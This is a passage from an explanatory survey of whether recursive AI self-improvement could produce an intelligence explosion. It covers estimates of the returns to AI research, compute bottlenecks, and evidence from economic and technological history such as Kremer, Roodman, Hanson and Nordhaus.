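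The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff (1985) gave an early example of shrinking generation times in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. He supposed that the cost of computing halved every four years with a constant research community. Once AI had doubled the size of that community, costs would halve in two years, and cheaper computing would pay for still more AI researchers. In his equations, the community becomes infinitely large after 4.6 years if a year's budget can buy enough machines, at the initial price, to match the whole human community of computer scientists. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11.1 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.5.

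Ord notes that if AI does all the research, this simplifies to the series that Chalmers also used, in which the doubling times for computing speed add up to four years. Both conditions of the theorem hold.

If no doubling can take less than three months, roughly the time it takes to train a new leading model, the doublings take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and every later one also takes 3. After four years, when the original version reaches infinity, computing speed is 32 times its starting level. From then on it grows exponentially, increasing 16-fold each year. It reaches 512 times its starting level after five years and about 8,000 times after six.

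The outcome also depends on how much each turn adds. With a three-month minimum generation time, adding a fixed amount per turn gives linear growth, and adding a fixed percentage gives exponential growth. If the percentage keeps rising, growth is faster than exponential but still has no singularity. The doubling time then shrinks towards zero while the generation time stays at three months, because a single turn can contain many doublings. Shorter doubling times are therefore not evidence of an approaching singularity. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

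Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar conclusion from a continuous equation with a delay. Burtsev uses the ratio of how much an improvement raises later research productivity to how quickly further progress gets harder. If this ratio is above 1, the effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next, as in Yudkowsky's chain reaction. Larger budgets speed this up only to a point. With a ratio of 1.2 and a three-month cycle, for example, the effect of a small improvement could grow at most 1.2-fold per cycle, or about twofold a year, however much a company spent.

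The ratio can also be above 1 for the industry when it is below 1 for every company in it. For example, if each unit of progress at either of two companies leads to 0.7 further units at the same company and 0.4 at the other, neither could sustain the process alone, but their combined ratio is 1.1.

### What would end the run

Some growth theorists reject models that reach infinity. Sandberg describes a paper in which a model counts as plausible only if knowledge never becomes infinite in finite time and never started from zero at a finite date in the past. Only p = 1 meets both conditions. Sandberg instead treats an infinity as a sign that a model has stopped applying. He replies that Newton's theory of gravity also contains infinities, and physicists still use it where it works.

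Solomonoff treated his own infinity the same way, but still thought it very likely that the research community would grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years before that point.

Physics alone would rule out a literal infinity for many quantities. By Sandberg's figures, a one-kilogram object one metre in size can store at most about 10⁴³ bits. A terabyte of memory could double only about 100 times before reaching that limit. The curve for λ − β = 0.1 reaches its hundredth doubling less than two days before its singularity, so a limit of this size would remove the infinity but leave almost all of the 60 months unchanged.

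Other limits could apply much earlier. Ord notes that the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network far short of the best possible algorithm. Training data may lack information that people have never written down. The first system to improve itself might also have flaws that stop it before it reaches any of these limits. An explosion could therefore end well below the greatest possible intelligence, and different explosions could end at different levels.

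Ord thinks a minimum generation time is an especially likely limit. Some improvement loops take seconds, as when an AI system rewrites the software that gives it tools and instructions, but they change only a small part of the system and would probably soon run out of improvements. Designing a better training method takes months, and replacing today's chip-printing technology takes decades. Ord sketches a path on which growth is exponential at human speed, accelerates as AI shortens the loop, settles into a much faster exponential at machine speed, and finally levels off.

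Some measures are an exception to the rule that nothing real becomes infinite, because they can do so harmlessly. If an AI system stops making mistakes on a set of tasks, its average time between failures becomes infinite, although its accuracy has only risen to 100%. Ord gives METR's time horizon as a similar case. It could in principle become infinite while the system still lacked creativity or the ability to learn from experience.

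If a quantity reaches infinity on some date, so does its logarithm, so the choice between the two matters less for claims about a singularity than for claims about acceleration. This avoids part of the problem with scales that Lewis described, but only for singularities, which are not the question of most practical interest.

Even that question is hard to answer from measurements. If AI capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the next, growth would be faster than exponential, but the pattern would never produce a singularity, even if it continued forever. Whether one occurs depends on every later cycle of the feedback loop, and strong gains in one period can make up for weak gains in another. Ord therefore treats a measured exponent above 1 as only limited evidence for an explosion.

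Ord told the podcaster Rob Wiblin in July 2026 that recursive self-improvement probably would not set off an intelligence explosion, but he does not conclude that it is safe. If AI made research ten times faster and changed nothing else, the growth curve would keep its shape, but each year would bring as much progress as human researchers would make in a decade. A technology whose performance had been doubling every year would improve about a thousandfold in a year, and governments and safety researchers would have a tenth of the time to respond to each advance.

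## Estimates of whether AI research could sustain its own acceleration

In the standard equations, software progress keeps accelerating if the returns to research, r, are above 1, meaning that doubling research effort more than doubles software efficiency. Several researchers have estimated r from the recent history of AI. Most of their central estimates are a little above 1, but most of their ranges extend below it.

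### Inferring r from past progress

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, calculated r by dividing the rate of software progress by the growth rate of research effort. They measured software progress in several areas of machine learning and computer science, and used the number of human researchers in the field as a proxy for research effort.

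In computer vision, for example, the compute needed to classify images at a given accuracy has halved about every nine months. If the number of researchers doubled every twelve months over the same period, r would be 12/9, or 1.33. If it doubled every six months, r would be 0.67, so a mistake in counting researchers can reverse the answer. The halving time is also uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 25 months, which would put r between about 0.5 and 3 if the number of researchers doubled yearly.

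*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows why dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of the number of researchers gives r. While efficiency grows at a constant percentage rate, the added researchers only offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements, so the ratio measures the relative strength of these two effects. Once AI makes progress speed up, the ratio no longer equals r.

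Eth and Davidson concluded that software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, based a central figure on computer vision. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho had studied computer chess in 2024, and Ho and Parker Whitfill published figures for language models and computer vision in 2025. Tadepalli collects the results:

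| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several | none given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |

These estimates are less independent than they appear in the table. Davidson and Houlden say that their paper and Eth and Davidson's both draw heavily on estimates that Besiroglu and co-authors published in 2024. The results also depend a great deal on which field is chosen, and nobody knows which field's past best predicts what automated AI research would achieve.

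### How large and how fast

Davidson and Houlden's model starts when AI can do all AI research. Predicting how much software would then improve, and how soon, requires three quantities besides r: how much progress speeds up at that moment, how far software is from its limits, and how much efficiency is lost when many researchers work in parallel.

By a rough calculation, the initial speed-up needed for software efficiency to grow a thousandfold in the year after automation depends heavily on r. Suppose that efficiency doubles every nine months before automation, and that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by 52%. If r is 1.2, Davidson and Houlden's central value, progress would at first have to become about six times as fast. A threefold speed-up would be enough if r is 3.6, the top of their range, but progress would have to become about 440 times as fast if r is 0.4, the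 bottom.

Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports that Davidson considers a thousandfold leap in capabilities possible within a year. That would compress about seven and a half years of software progress into one, and it could happen only if software still had that much room to improve. The article also mentions research based on interviews with AI researchers, which suggests that automation could make progress two to twenty times as fast.

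Automation could still speed up progress temporarily if r is below 1. With r at 0.4 and a sixfold initial speed-up, efficiency would double three times in under ten months. The fourth doubling alone would take about ten months, longer than a doubling took before automation.

Eth and Davidson also considered two obstacles that r does not capture. Training a new model from scratch takes months, and testing ideas often requires expensive experiments. They answered that better algorithms have made both training runs and experiments more efficient, so both could keep getting faster. A thousandfold gain would not need the ever-shorter rounds that Ord showed a true singularity requires.

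### Two thresholds instead of one

Davidson and Houlden begin with fully automated research. In Tadepalli's model, some tasks still need people at the start, and AI research can sustain its own acceleration only if efficiency returns and capability returns are both above 1. *Efficiency returns* are the number of times AI's research output per unit of compute doubles for each doubling of research effort. The tasks that only people can do limit total research, and *capability returns* are the number of times that limit doubles for each doubling of research effort.

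The gain from AI depends on both the share of research tasks it can do and the amount of AI labour available, and neither can make up for a shortage of the other. With Tadepalli's baseline figures, if AI can do half of all research tasks, total research can never exceed about six times what the human staff could do alone, however cheap AI becomes. If AI can do 90% of tasks, the limit rises to about 370 times, but a company also needs enough AI labour to reach it. If its chips can run AI labour worth nine times its human staff, even automating every task can multiply total research by ten at most.

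Tadepalli estimated efficiency returns by combining four measures of how quickly the compute AI needs for the same task has fallen. They imply that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year. Research staff at leading companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year, which gives efficiency returns of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

Used alone, the four measures would give efficiency returns ranging from about 0.1 to 1.36. The most heavily weighted measure, which would give 1.36, is based on the falling price of running openly available models at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, after allowing for cheaper hardware. The compute needed to train language models to a fixed standard would give 1.15, and computer vision would give 1.07. The fourth measure counts only improvements that help models of every size equally. These improvements added up to only a 2.6-fold gain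 between 2012 and 2023, which would give about 0.1.

Capability returns are harder to estimate because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Tadepalli instead used METR's time horizons, which had been doubling every 131 days, and attributed 46% of that growth to better software rather than more compute. Tadepalli then estimated how research work is divided between short and long tasks. In the baseline estimate, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. This gives capability returns of 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

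Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input from its plausible range. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of them. Only efficiency fell short in 37%, only capability in 7%, and both in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to span the published evidence.

The more robust result is that efficiency is more likely to be the obstacle, since it had the lower returns in 80% of the simulations. The rate of efficiency progress is also the largest source of uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of that uncertainty, while knowing the other five inputs together would remove 24%. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

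Tadepalli acknowledges leaving out the compute that companies use for experiments. If it were counted as a research input, inputs would have grown about 3.2-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold, and the central estimate of efficiency returns would fall from 1.07 to 0.80. Tadepalli includes the higher growth rate only as the top of a range.

### If experiments are the scarce input

Suppose AI makes a company's research labour a thousand times more plentiful, but the company has no additional chips for experiments. The extra researchers might make up for this by designing experiments more carefully, testing ideas on small models and discarding bad ideas without testing them. Labour and compute would then be *substitutes*. Alternatively, large experiments might be the only way to find out whether the new ideas work, so testing them would have to wait until chips were free. In that case, labour and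 compute would be *complements*.

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. The table shows the effect of σ if labour and compute start out equally important.

| σ | Research effort with 1,000 times the labour | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | unchanged |
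| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.9 | 17 times | 512 times |
| 1 | 32 times | none |
| 2 | 266 times | none |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what this means for software. If σ is above 1, r only has to exceed the usual threshold of 1. If σ is exactly 1 and the two inputs are equally important, r has to exceed 2. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires improvements to get easier to find so quickly that even a fixed number of human researchers could set one off, a condition Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

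To estimate σ, they collected 27 yearly observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how much more compute per employee the companies used as compute became cheaper relative to wages. Treating all research compute alike, they estimated σ at 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes.

They then assumed that what matters is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. On that assumption, they estimated σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

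The same history produces both results because compute got cheaper while the largest models got bigger. Companies bought so much of the cheaper compute that wages fell as a share of their spending, as one would expect if compute could replace labour. But the cost of a single experiment at the largest scale rose faster than wages. If those experiments are the real input, companies spent a growing share of their money on something getting more expensive, as one would expect if they could not do without it.

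The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was one-third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption also fixes the number of large experiments, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different split for OpenAI in the same year, with about 90% of research and development compute going to experiments and 10% to final training runs. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the estimates of σ, but a ratio that changed over time could.

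The first estimate is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated them another way, although they describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar. A value below 1 means the inputs are complements, but one this close to 1 would still let research effort grow several-hundredfold before reaching its limit.

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms let experiments use less compute, but this does not fully answer the second version. If algorithms become ten times as efficient, a company can run ten times as many experiments of the old kind. But its largest models also improve, and experiments at the new frontier still need as much compute as before, so the company can run only the same number of them.

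The dispute thus depends largely on whether small experiments can predict what will work in large models. If researchers can learn what they need from models a thousandth of the size, the compute for one large experiment can run a thousand small ones. Whitfill and Wu point out that drawing conclusions from small experiments affects whether an explosion is possible only if AI keeps getting better at it.

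The history of language models gives some reason to doubt that AI research could sustain its own acceleration. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older model designs with and without certain innovations, and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. About 2,700-fold of that came from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training. Researchers may underestimate such changes in small experiments, and a company whose training compute had stopped growing might find fewer of them.

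Cunningham and colleagues propose a direct test, which would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute and compare how much progress they make, but they note that it would be expensive. Varying AI labour instead of human labour would be cheaper. The cheapest option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would expect with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

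### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues also estimated whether AI progress is already sustaining its own acceleration. They multiplied r by how much research effort rises when AI gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and by how many points AI gains as software becomes more efficient. They set r to 1, and data on past models suggested that AI gains about 4.5 points each time software efficiency doubles. With these values, AI progress sustains its own acceleration if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15%.

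Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Engineers at Anthropic later estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, which is a gain of roughly 9% per point, compounded. A gain of 15% per point would have made them about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, but also that each point is becoming more valuable. Their calculation predates METR's report on the speed-up at Anthropic.

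The result depends on the same uncertain quantity as Tadepalli's. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency triples every year, but also cite an estimate of tenfold. At tenfold, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to roughly 7% a point, so a 9% gain would be enough. In METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

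The futurist Ramez Naam estimates a much wider gap. In September 2026 he wrote that, on the best current data, the loop would have to be roughly 5–10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to keep improving very quickly and to become superhuman in fields where computers can check answers, such as formal mathematics. He does not expect a runaway process without a major conceptual breakthrough, though he admits forecasters have often underestimated AI.

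Cunningham and colleagues' method can give a similar answer, with a large shortfall instead of a fairly small one, if labour counts for only part of research. Suppose AI has made staff two to four times as productive, but their work accounts for a third of research effort and the compute used for experiments accounts for the rest. Each index point then raises research effort by only about 1.5% to 3%, and the loop would have to be 5 to 11 times stronger to reach the threshold. One-third is a reasonable figure to try because one estimate puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing a model.

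The main assumption on which Naam and Tadepalli differ is the value of extra AI labour. In Tadepalli's model, AI that is twice as efficient supplies twice as much labour for every automated task. Tadepalli allows for researchers duplicating one another's work, but estimates the size of this loss from a period when companies were hiring people. Tadepalli therefore assumes that an extra AI researcher is as useful as an extra human researcher was.

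Naam disputes this in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* He argues that running more agents in parallel solves many problems faster but does much less to make harder problems solvable, and that this second benefit may stop growing. If he is right, doubling AI labour adds less to research than doubling the staff used to. Tadepalli's central estimate of efficiency returns is only 7% above the threshold of 1, so a small loss of this kind would bring it below the threshold.

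Naam's evidence is mostly about many copies of existing models, and he would like more experimental data. In Tadepalli's model, AI becomes able to do new tasks as it improves, so progress does not depend on today's models making breakthroughs just because there are many of them. Naam's argument is therefore a much stronger objection to the efficiency estimate than to the capability estimate.

Naam has a separate reason to doubt the capability estimate. OpenAI's internal data for the first seven months of 2026 suggest that its models could complete research tasks of only about 15 minutes with 80% reliability. Tadepalli's calculation uses only the rate at which time horizons grow, so a short horizon does not by itself contradict it. But Naam says the July figure was similar to the average for the whole period. If the time horizon on real research tasks is hardly growing, capability returns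 could be far below 3.45.

Naam also stresses that improving AI brings diminishing returns at every step. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes a related argument by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of AI progress has taken more resources than the last and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Like Thorstad's version, their argument makes an explosion less likely but does not rule one out.

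### Feedback through the wider economy

All these estimates hold the number of chips fixed, but revenue from better AI can pay for more chips and data, as in the economy-wide model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues. Cunningham and colleagues show how such loops combine. If the software loop has a strength of 0.6 and two loops that run through revenue have strengths of 0.3 and 0.2, none reaches the threshold alone, but their combined strength of 1.1 exceeds it.

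The loops through revenue are slower because companies have to sell products, raise money and build data centres before they can use the extra compute. So far, AI shows little sign of raising output across the whole economy. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. But an AI company can buy chips with its own revenue or investors' money, without waiting for national income to rise.

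Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) emphasize the opposite force in *Past automation and future A.I.*, where "weak links", or bottlenecks, restrain explosive growth. Tadepalli's model of AI research works in almost the same way. The important difference is that a growing economy can build more machines, while a software explosion has to get more AI labour from existing chips.

### Extrapolating beyond the data

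Tadepalli's capability estimate depends largely on very few long tasks. Skilled people were timed on the tasks it uses, and only 15 took them more than four hours. None took more than 18.5 hours, although research projects often take weeks or months. Tadepalli assumes that the pattern among those 15 tasks continues for much longer ones. When the calculation includes every task over one hour, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 30% of the remaining work instead of 60%, and capability returns fall from 3.45 to about 1.4.

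The measurements also come from different periods. Most figures for research staff start in late 2022, figures for the price of running models cover April 2024 to November 2025, and some figures for training go back to 2012. If research staff grew more slowly before 2022, dividing early software progress by recent staff growth would underestimate r.

Measuring research effort by counting only people can make r look too high. If AI is doing a growing part of the research, total effort is rising faster than the number of employees, and some of the progress that researchers credit to high returns may come from more work. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

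Even a correct estimate of r would describe only the improvements companies have made so far. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with some parts of model development than with others, which could produce a "growth spurt" that looks self-sustaining for a while. As in Thorstad's algorithm example, the parts AI could not improve would eventually limit overall progress.

Progress could also be faster than the existing models predict if AI researchers became better than a company's best people at choosing what to study. No company has had such AI researchers yet. Tadepalli's model treats this ability as just another gain in efficiency. Past data on human researchers cannot show how much the improved judgment would help, or whether it would reduce the need for large experiments.

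A self-sustaining acceleration in software would not necessarily lead to superintelligence either. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as optimizing code, from the broad abilities that most of the economy needs. Narrow abilities could accelerate while broad ones improved slowly, for example because there was too little training data for work whose quality is hard to check. The estimates of r would be the same whether or not broad abilities kept up, because they measure how efficiently AI performs tasks that researchers have already chosen.

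## Evidence from economic and technological history

Estimates of the returns to AI research rest on about a decade of data. Economic history covers a far longer period, in which growth sped up enormously. The world economy doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas its earliest doublings perhaps took thousands of years. Whether this history makes another acceleration likely depends on what caused the earlier ones and whether AI could recreate that cause.

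### Growth over ten thousand years

The economist Michael Kremer offered a simple explanation in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). More people have more ideas, and everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it. For most of history, better technology produced more food, which supported more people, who had still more ideas. In the simplest version, the growth rate of population is proportional to population. This is runaway growth with an exponent, p, of 2, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

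Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By 1500 the larger regions, which had started with more people, had better technology and denser populations, as the theory predicts.

In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues used a curve of this kind to model world population, which reached infinity in their model on Friday, 13 November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), population growth began to fall behind the curve around 1993. An article by Open Philanthropy describes how, in most of the world, people have become richer and women are having fewer children, so better technology no longer produces more people.

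Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a similar curve to total world output since 10,000 BC, with random shocks to represent events such as epidemics. His preferred estimate of p is 1.55, so each doubling takes about 68% as long as the last. After the 19-year doubling that ended in 2019, the next three would take about 13, 9 and 6 years, and output would reach infinity around 2060. Roodman's full model gives a median date of 2047 for this, and a chance of about 1 in 10⁶⁹ that it never happens.

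Roodman concludes that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest. It could grow enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse, though he does not expect output to become infinite. In one of his simulations, the economy begins to grow explosively, uses up its natural resources and falls to zero.

The model does badly on recent decades, which matter most for a forecast. Since 1960, growth has fallen increasingly short of its predictions. An explosion in 2047 implies that an economy the size of 2019's should grow by more than 6% a year, but output had grown by less than 4% a year since 2000. The method also gives strange results for other data. When Roodman applied it to output per person, the median explosion date was before 6600 BC.

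*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) describes economic history as a few long periods of exponential growth, each far faster than the last.

| Growth mode | Doubling time | Doublings of world output due to this mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | more than 9.2 so far |

If the next mode speeds up growth as much as earlier ones did, the world economy will double about every one to two weeks. Hanson admitted that this sounds fantastic, but thought forecasts of the earlier transitions would have sounded just as fantastic.

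The figure looks precise only because the few past transitions behind it happened to be similar in size. When Hanson combined the exponential curves in a simpler way, the possible doubling times ranged from 18 days to four years. His preferred model has also predicted faster growth than occurred. It implies that output should have been doubling about every 12½ years by 2020, but the latest doubling took 19 years.

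### A smooth curve or a few jumps

On a smooth curve like Kremer's, growth speeds up because the economy gets larger, so further growth should bring further acceleration. If growth has instead sped up in a few jumps, it will accelerate again only with another jump, and fitting a curve to the earlier jumps is a poor way to predict when that will happen.

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) argued that the ancient data are too poor to tell these two patterns apart. As far as he could determine, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC all trace back to one speculative paragraph in an older book. Growth clearly rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but Garfinkel found almost no evidence that this continued an older trend. The best-grounded datasets were weak evidence against a smooth curve.

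Christiano, who proposed the output-doubling test for a slow take-off, accepted much of this in a reply. The usual figures show faster growth from AD 1 to 1500 than in the preceding ten thousand years, but a 50% error in the population estimate for AD 1 could change that. He still thought the smooth curve was more likely to be right, because growth has sped up fairly continuously since 1500, when the data are more reliable. A model with three separate growth rates also has more adjustable numbers, so it would fit the past better even if it were wrong.

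Roodman also replied to *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*. He objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether p is exactly 2, even though any value above 1 leads to a singularity. But he found it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, and that all the episodes are over. He added that jumps do not rule out a singularity. If Hanson's next mode doubled the economy within days, the mode after that could follow almost immediately and double it in seconds.

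Research on productivity provides some evidence for the jumps. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) found that total factor productivity, the part of output that extra labour and capital do not explain, rises by a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed percentage, and that this amount stepped up around 1650, 1830 and 1930. *Is Growth Additive?* (Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) found the same straight-line pattern across countries and periods, and in professional forecasts. These results do not directly contradict Kremer's, because population growth also raised total output.

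Garfinkel's objection discredits any date extrapolated from the ancient curve, but it is a weaker objection to the idea of a feedback loop. Kremer's loop stopped when prosperity no longer led to more people, but prosperity can still lead to more AI systems. If those systems can produce useful ideas, the loop could restart and run much faster, because copying software takes far less time than raising a child.

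### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2017) looks for signs of a singularity in recent American statistics. He starts by arguing that cheap computing alone cannot transform an economy, because production also needs labour, energy and materials, and people still need physical goods such as food. The outcome depends on whether computers and software can replace the scarce inputs, so the crucial number is again the elasticity of substitution, σ.

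In his example, σ is 1.25, the number of workers stays constant and the technology embodied in capital improves by 10% a year. Growth looks ordinary for decades, then goes off the chart after about 70 years. *Failed Singularity Model* points out that growth accelerates in this model even though the pace of innovation never changes. It accelerates because fast-improving capital gradually takes over from labour.

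Nordhaus defined the singularity as economic growth above 20% a year. In his example, growth passes that level when capital receives about 80% of all income. He then checked for six signs that the United States was on such a path.

| Sign | Result |
|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour (σ above 1) | Ambiguous: σ is close to 1 |
| Productivity growth is rising | No: it peaked in the 1950s |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes: at the recent pace, it would reach 80% around 2100 |
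| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | No: the overall ratio has slowly fallen |
| Computers, software and similar assets are a rising share of capital | Yes: at the recent pace, dominance is more than a century away |
| Productivity growth is rising in other industries, which would reveal unmeasured gains from computing | No |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. His data end around 2015, before large language models, and the two dates come from extending short trends in a straight line. A reader of *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a post about the paper, thought the paper relied on a small amount of short-term data and an opinionated model. The same reader still put the probability of a singularity by 2100 below 50%, based only on economic arguments of this kind.

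The tests are also much better at detecting a slow transformation of the economy than a software intelligence explosion. An AI company that automated its research using existing chips would barely change the national capital stock or capital's share of income. All the tests could therefore be negative a few months before a hard take-off.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now follows the same six indicators over time and scores each by set rules. It warns that positive results would be consistent with explosive growth but would not prove it was coming.

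The second indicator may have begun to change. Fortune (2026) reported in February that economists were crediting AI with a revival in American productivity. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics said that output in the information and communication industries had risen in the third quarter of 2025 even though employment had fallen. Earlier job cuts probably corrected for overhiring during the pandemic, but Brown thought that continued cuts during a boom meant AI was contributing a great deal. Still, one good year is weak evidence of acceleration. American productivity growth also picked up in the late 1990s, but slowed again within about a decade.

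### More researchers for the same progress

The chip figures that Thorstad used against an intelligence explosion come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. Bloom and his co-authors measured research effort by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. Sustaining Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, required an eighteenfold rise in effort, so progress per unit of effort halved about every ten years. They found similar declines in farming, medicine and the American economy as a whole.

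These declines alone do not rule out an explosion. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled about four times. The returns to research, r, were therefore about 5, far above the threshold of 1.

For the American economy as a whole, by contrast, an estimate by Bloom and his co-authors, which Roodman cites, implies an r of about 0.3. Each doubling of productivity would require almost nine times as much research effort, so a feedback loop in which doubled productivity only doubled research effort would slow down.

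The two results differ so much partly because they measure different things. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip far less than doubles its value to the economy. Neither result can replace a direct estimate for AI software, and most central estimates for AI software lie between the two.

Past research effort also grew slowly because it depended on budgets and on people, who take decades to raise and train. The chip industry took 43 years to increase its research effort eighteenfold. If AI becomes 2.5 times as efficient every year, as Tadepalli estimates, a company with fully automated research could increase its AI labour eighteenfold in just over three years using the same chips. We cannot tell from history whether this labour would grow faster than ideas become harder to find, because the supply of researchers has never depended so directly on their own discoveries.

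Growth can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, if extra output also funds more machines, people and education. In Roodman's illustrative model of such an economy, the exponent for how existing technology affects further research would have to be below −9 to prevent instability. He calculates an exponent of about −3 from the figures of Bloom and his co-authors.

### Jumps in past technologies

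AI Impacts also searched the history of technology for large jumps. In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), Katja Grace reported on 38 trends, including the size of ships and the power of explosives. The group counted jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate. It found ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress at once on at least one measure, and 53 that were smaller or less certain.

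The most dramatic case was nuclear weapons, which delivered the equivalent of roughly 7,000 years of progress in explosive power per kilogram but no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. Another of the ten was the steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, which was far larger than any earlier ship but failed commercially. A huge jump on one measure may therefore have little effect on anything else.

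About a third of the trends contained at least one of these century-sized jumps. On average, a trend had a 0.1% chance of one in any given year, or about 2.5% over 25 years. The rate for technology in general is probably lower, since AI Impacts chose many of the trends because people had suggested that they contained jumps.

This base rate applies to a single measure, but AI has many. With 30 independent measures, the chance of at least one such jump within 25 years would be about 53%. Real measures of AI overlap, so the true chance would be lower, but a jump on one of them would still be much less surprising than a jump in AI as a whole.

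Measuring jumps in years of earlier progress also makes them harder to find in a field that is already moving fast. METR's time horizons had been doubling every 131 days in the data that Tadepalli used. At that rate, a leap from tasks that take a person an hour to tasks that take a working year of 2,000 hours would equal only about four years of progress. AI Impacts would not have counted it as a jump, although it could transform AI research. The low base rate is therefore reassuring about breaks in the trend, but much less so about how fast AI could advance without one.

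### Kurzweil's milestones

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns covers far more than economic growth. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he plotted milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer and showed that the gaps between them kept shrinking. Critics, including the biologist PZ Myers, objected that he had chosen events that fitted the pattern. Kurzweil had tried to answer this objection by plotting fifteen lists that other people had compiled, which showed much the same acceleration.

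Using other people's lists helps less than it seems to, because most people remember recent events in more detail. A list may include the computer and the internet separately but treat a million years of stone tools as one development. If it contains about as many events from the last hundred years as from the nine hundred before, and as many again from the nine thousand before that, the gaps between events will shrink towards the present no matter when the author lives. A scholar who made such a list in 1500 would have concluded that history was reaching its climax then.

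Estimates of historical acceleration can depend on a single event. In 1947 François Meyer, whose work Roodman describes, identified four upswings in human development, in 4500 BC, 550 BC, AD 1100 and 1750. The gaps between them are about 3,950, 1,650 and 650 years, each roughly 40% as long as the last. If that pattern continued, infinitely many upswings would occur before about 2200. But adding the printing press, around 1450, splits the last gap into gaps of 350 and 300 years, and most of the recent acceleration disappears.

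Kurzweil's curves for computing are much better evidence than his milestones. Nordhaus found that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2014. Selection becomes a problem when Kurzweil generalizes from computing to technology as a whole. Airliners, for example, fly no faster than they did in 1970.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* explains that in Kurzweil's theory, accelerating technology should make incomes grow faster and faster as the singularity approaches. But Nordhaus's figures show that US productivity growth slowed after 1970, even as computers improved enormously.

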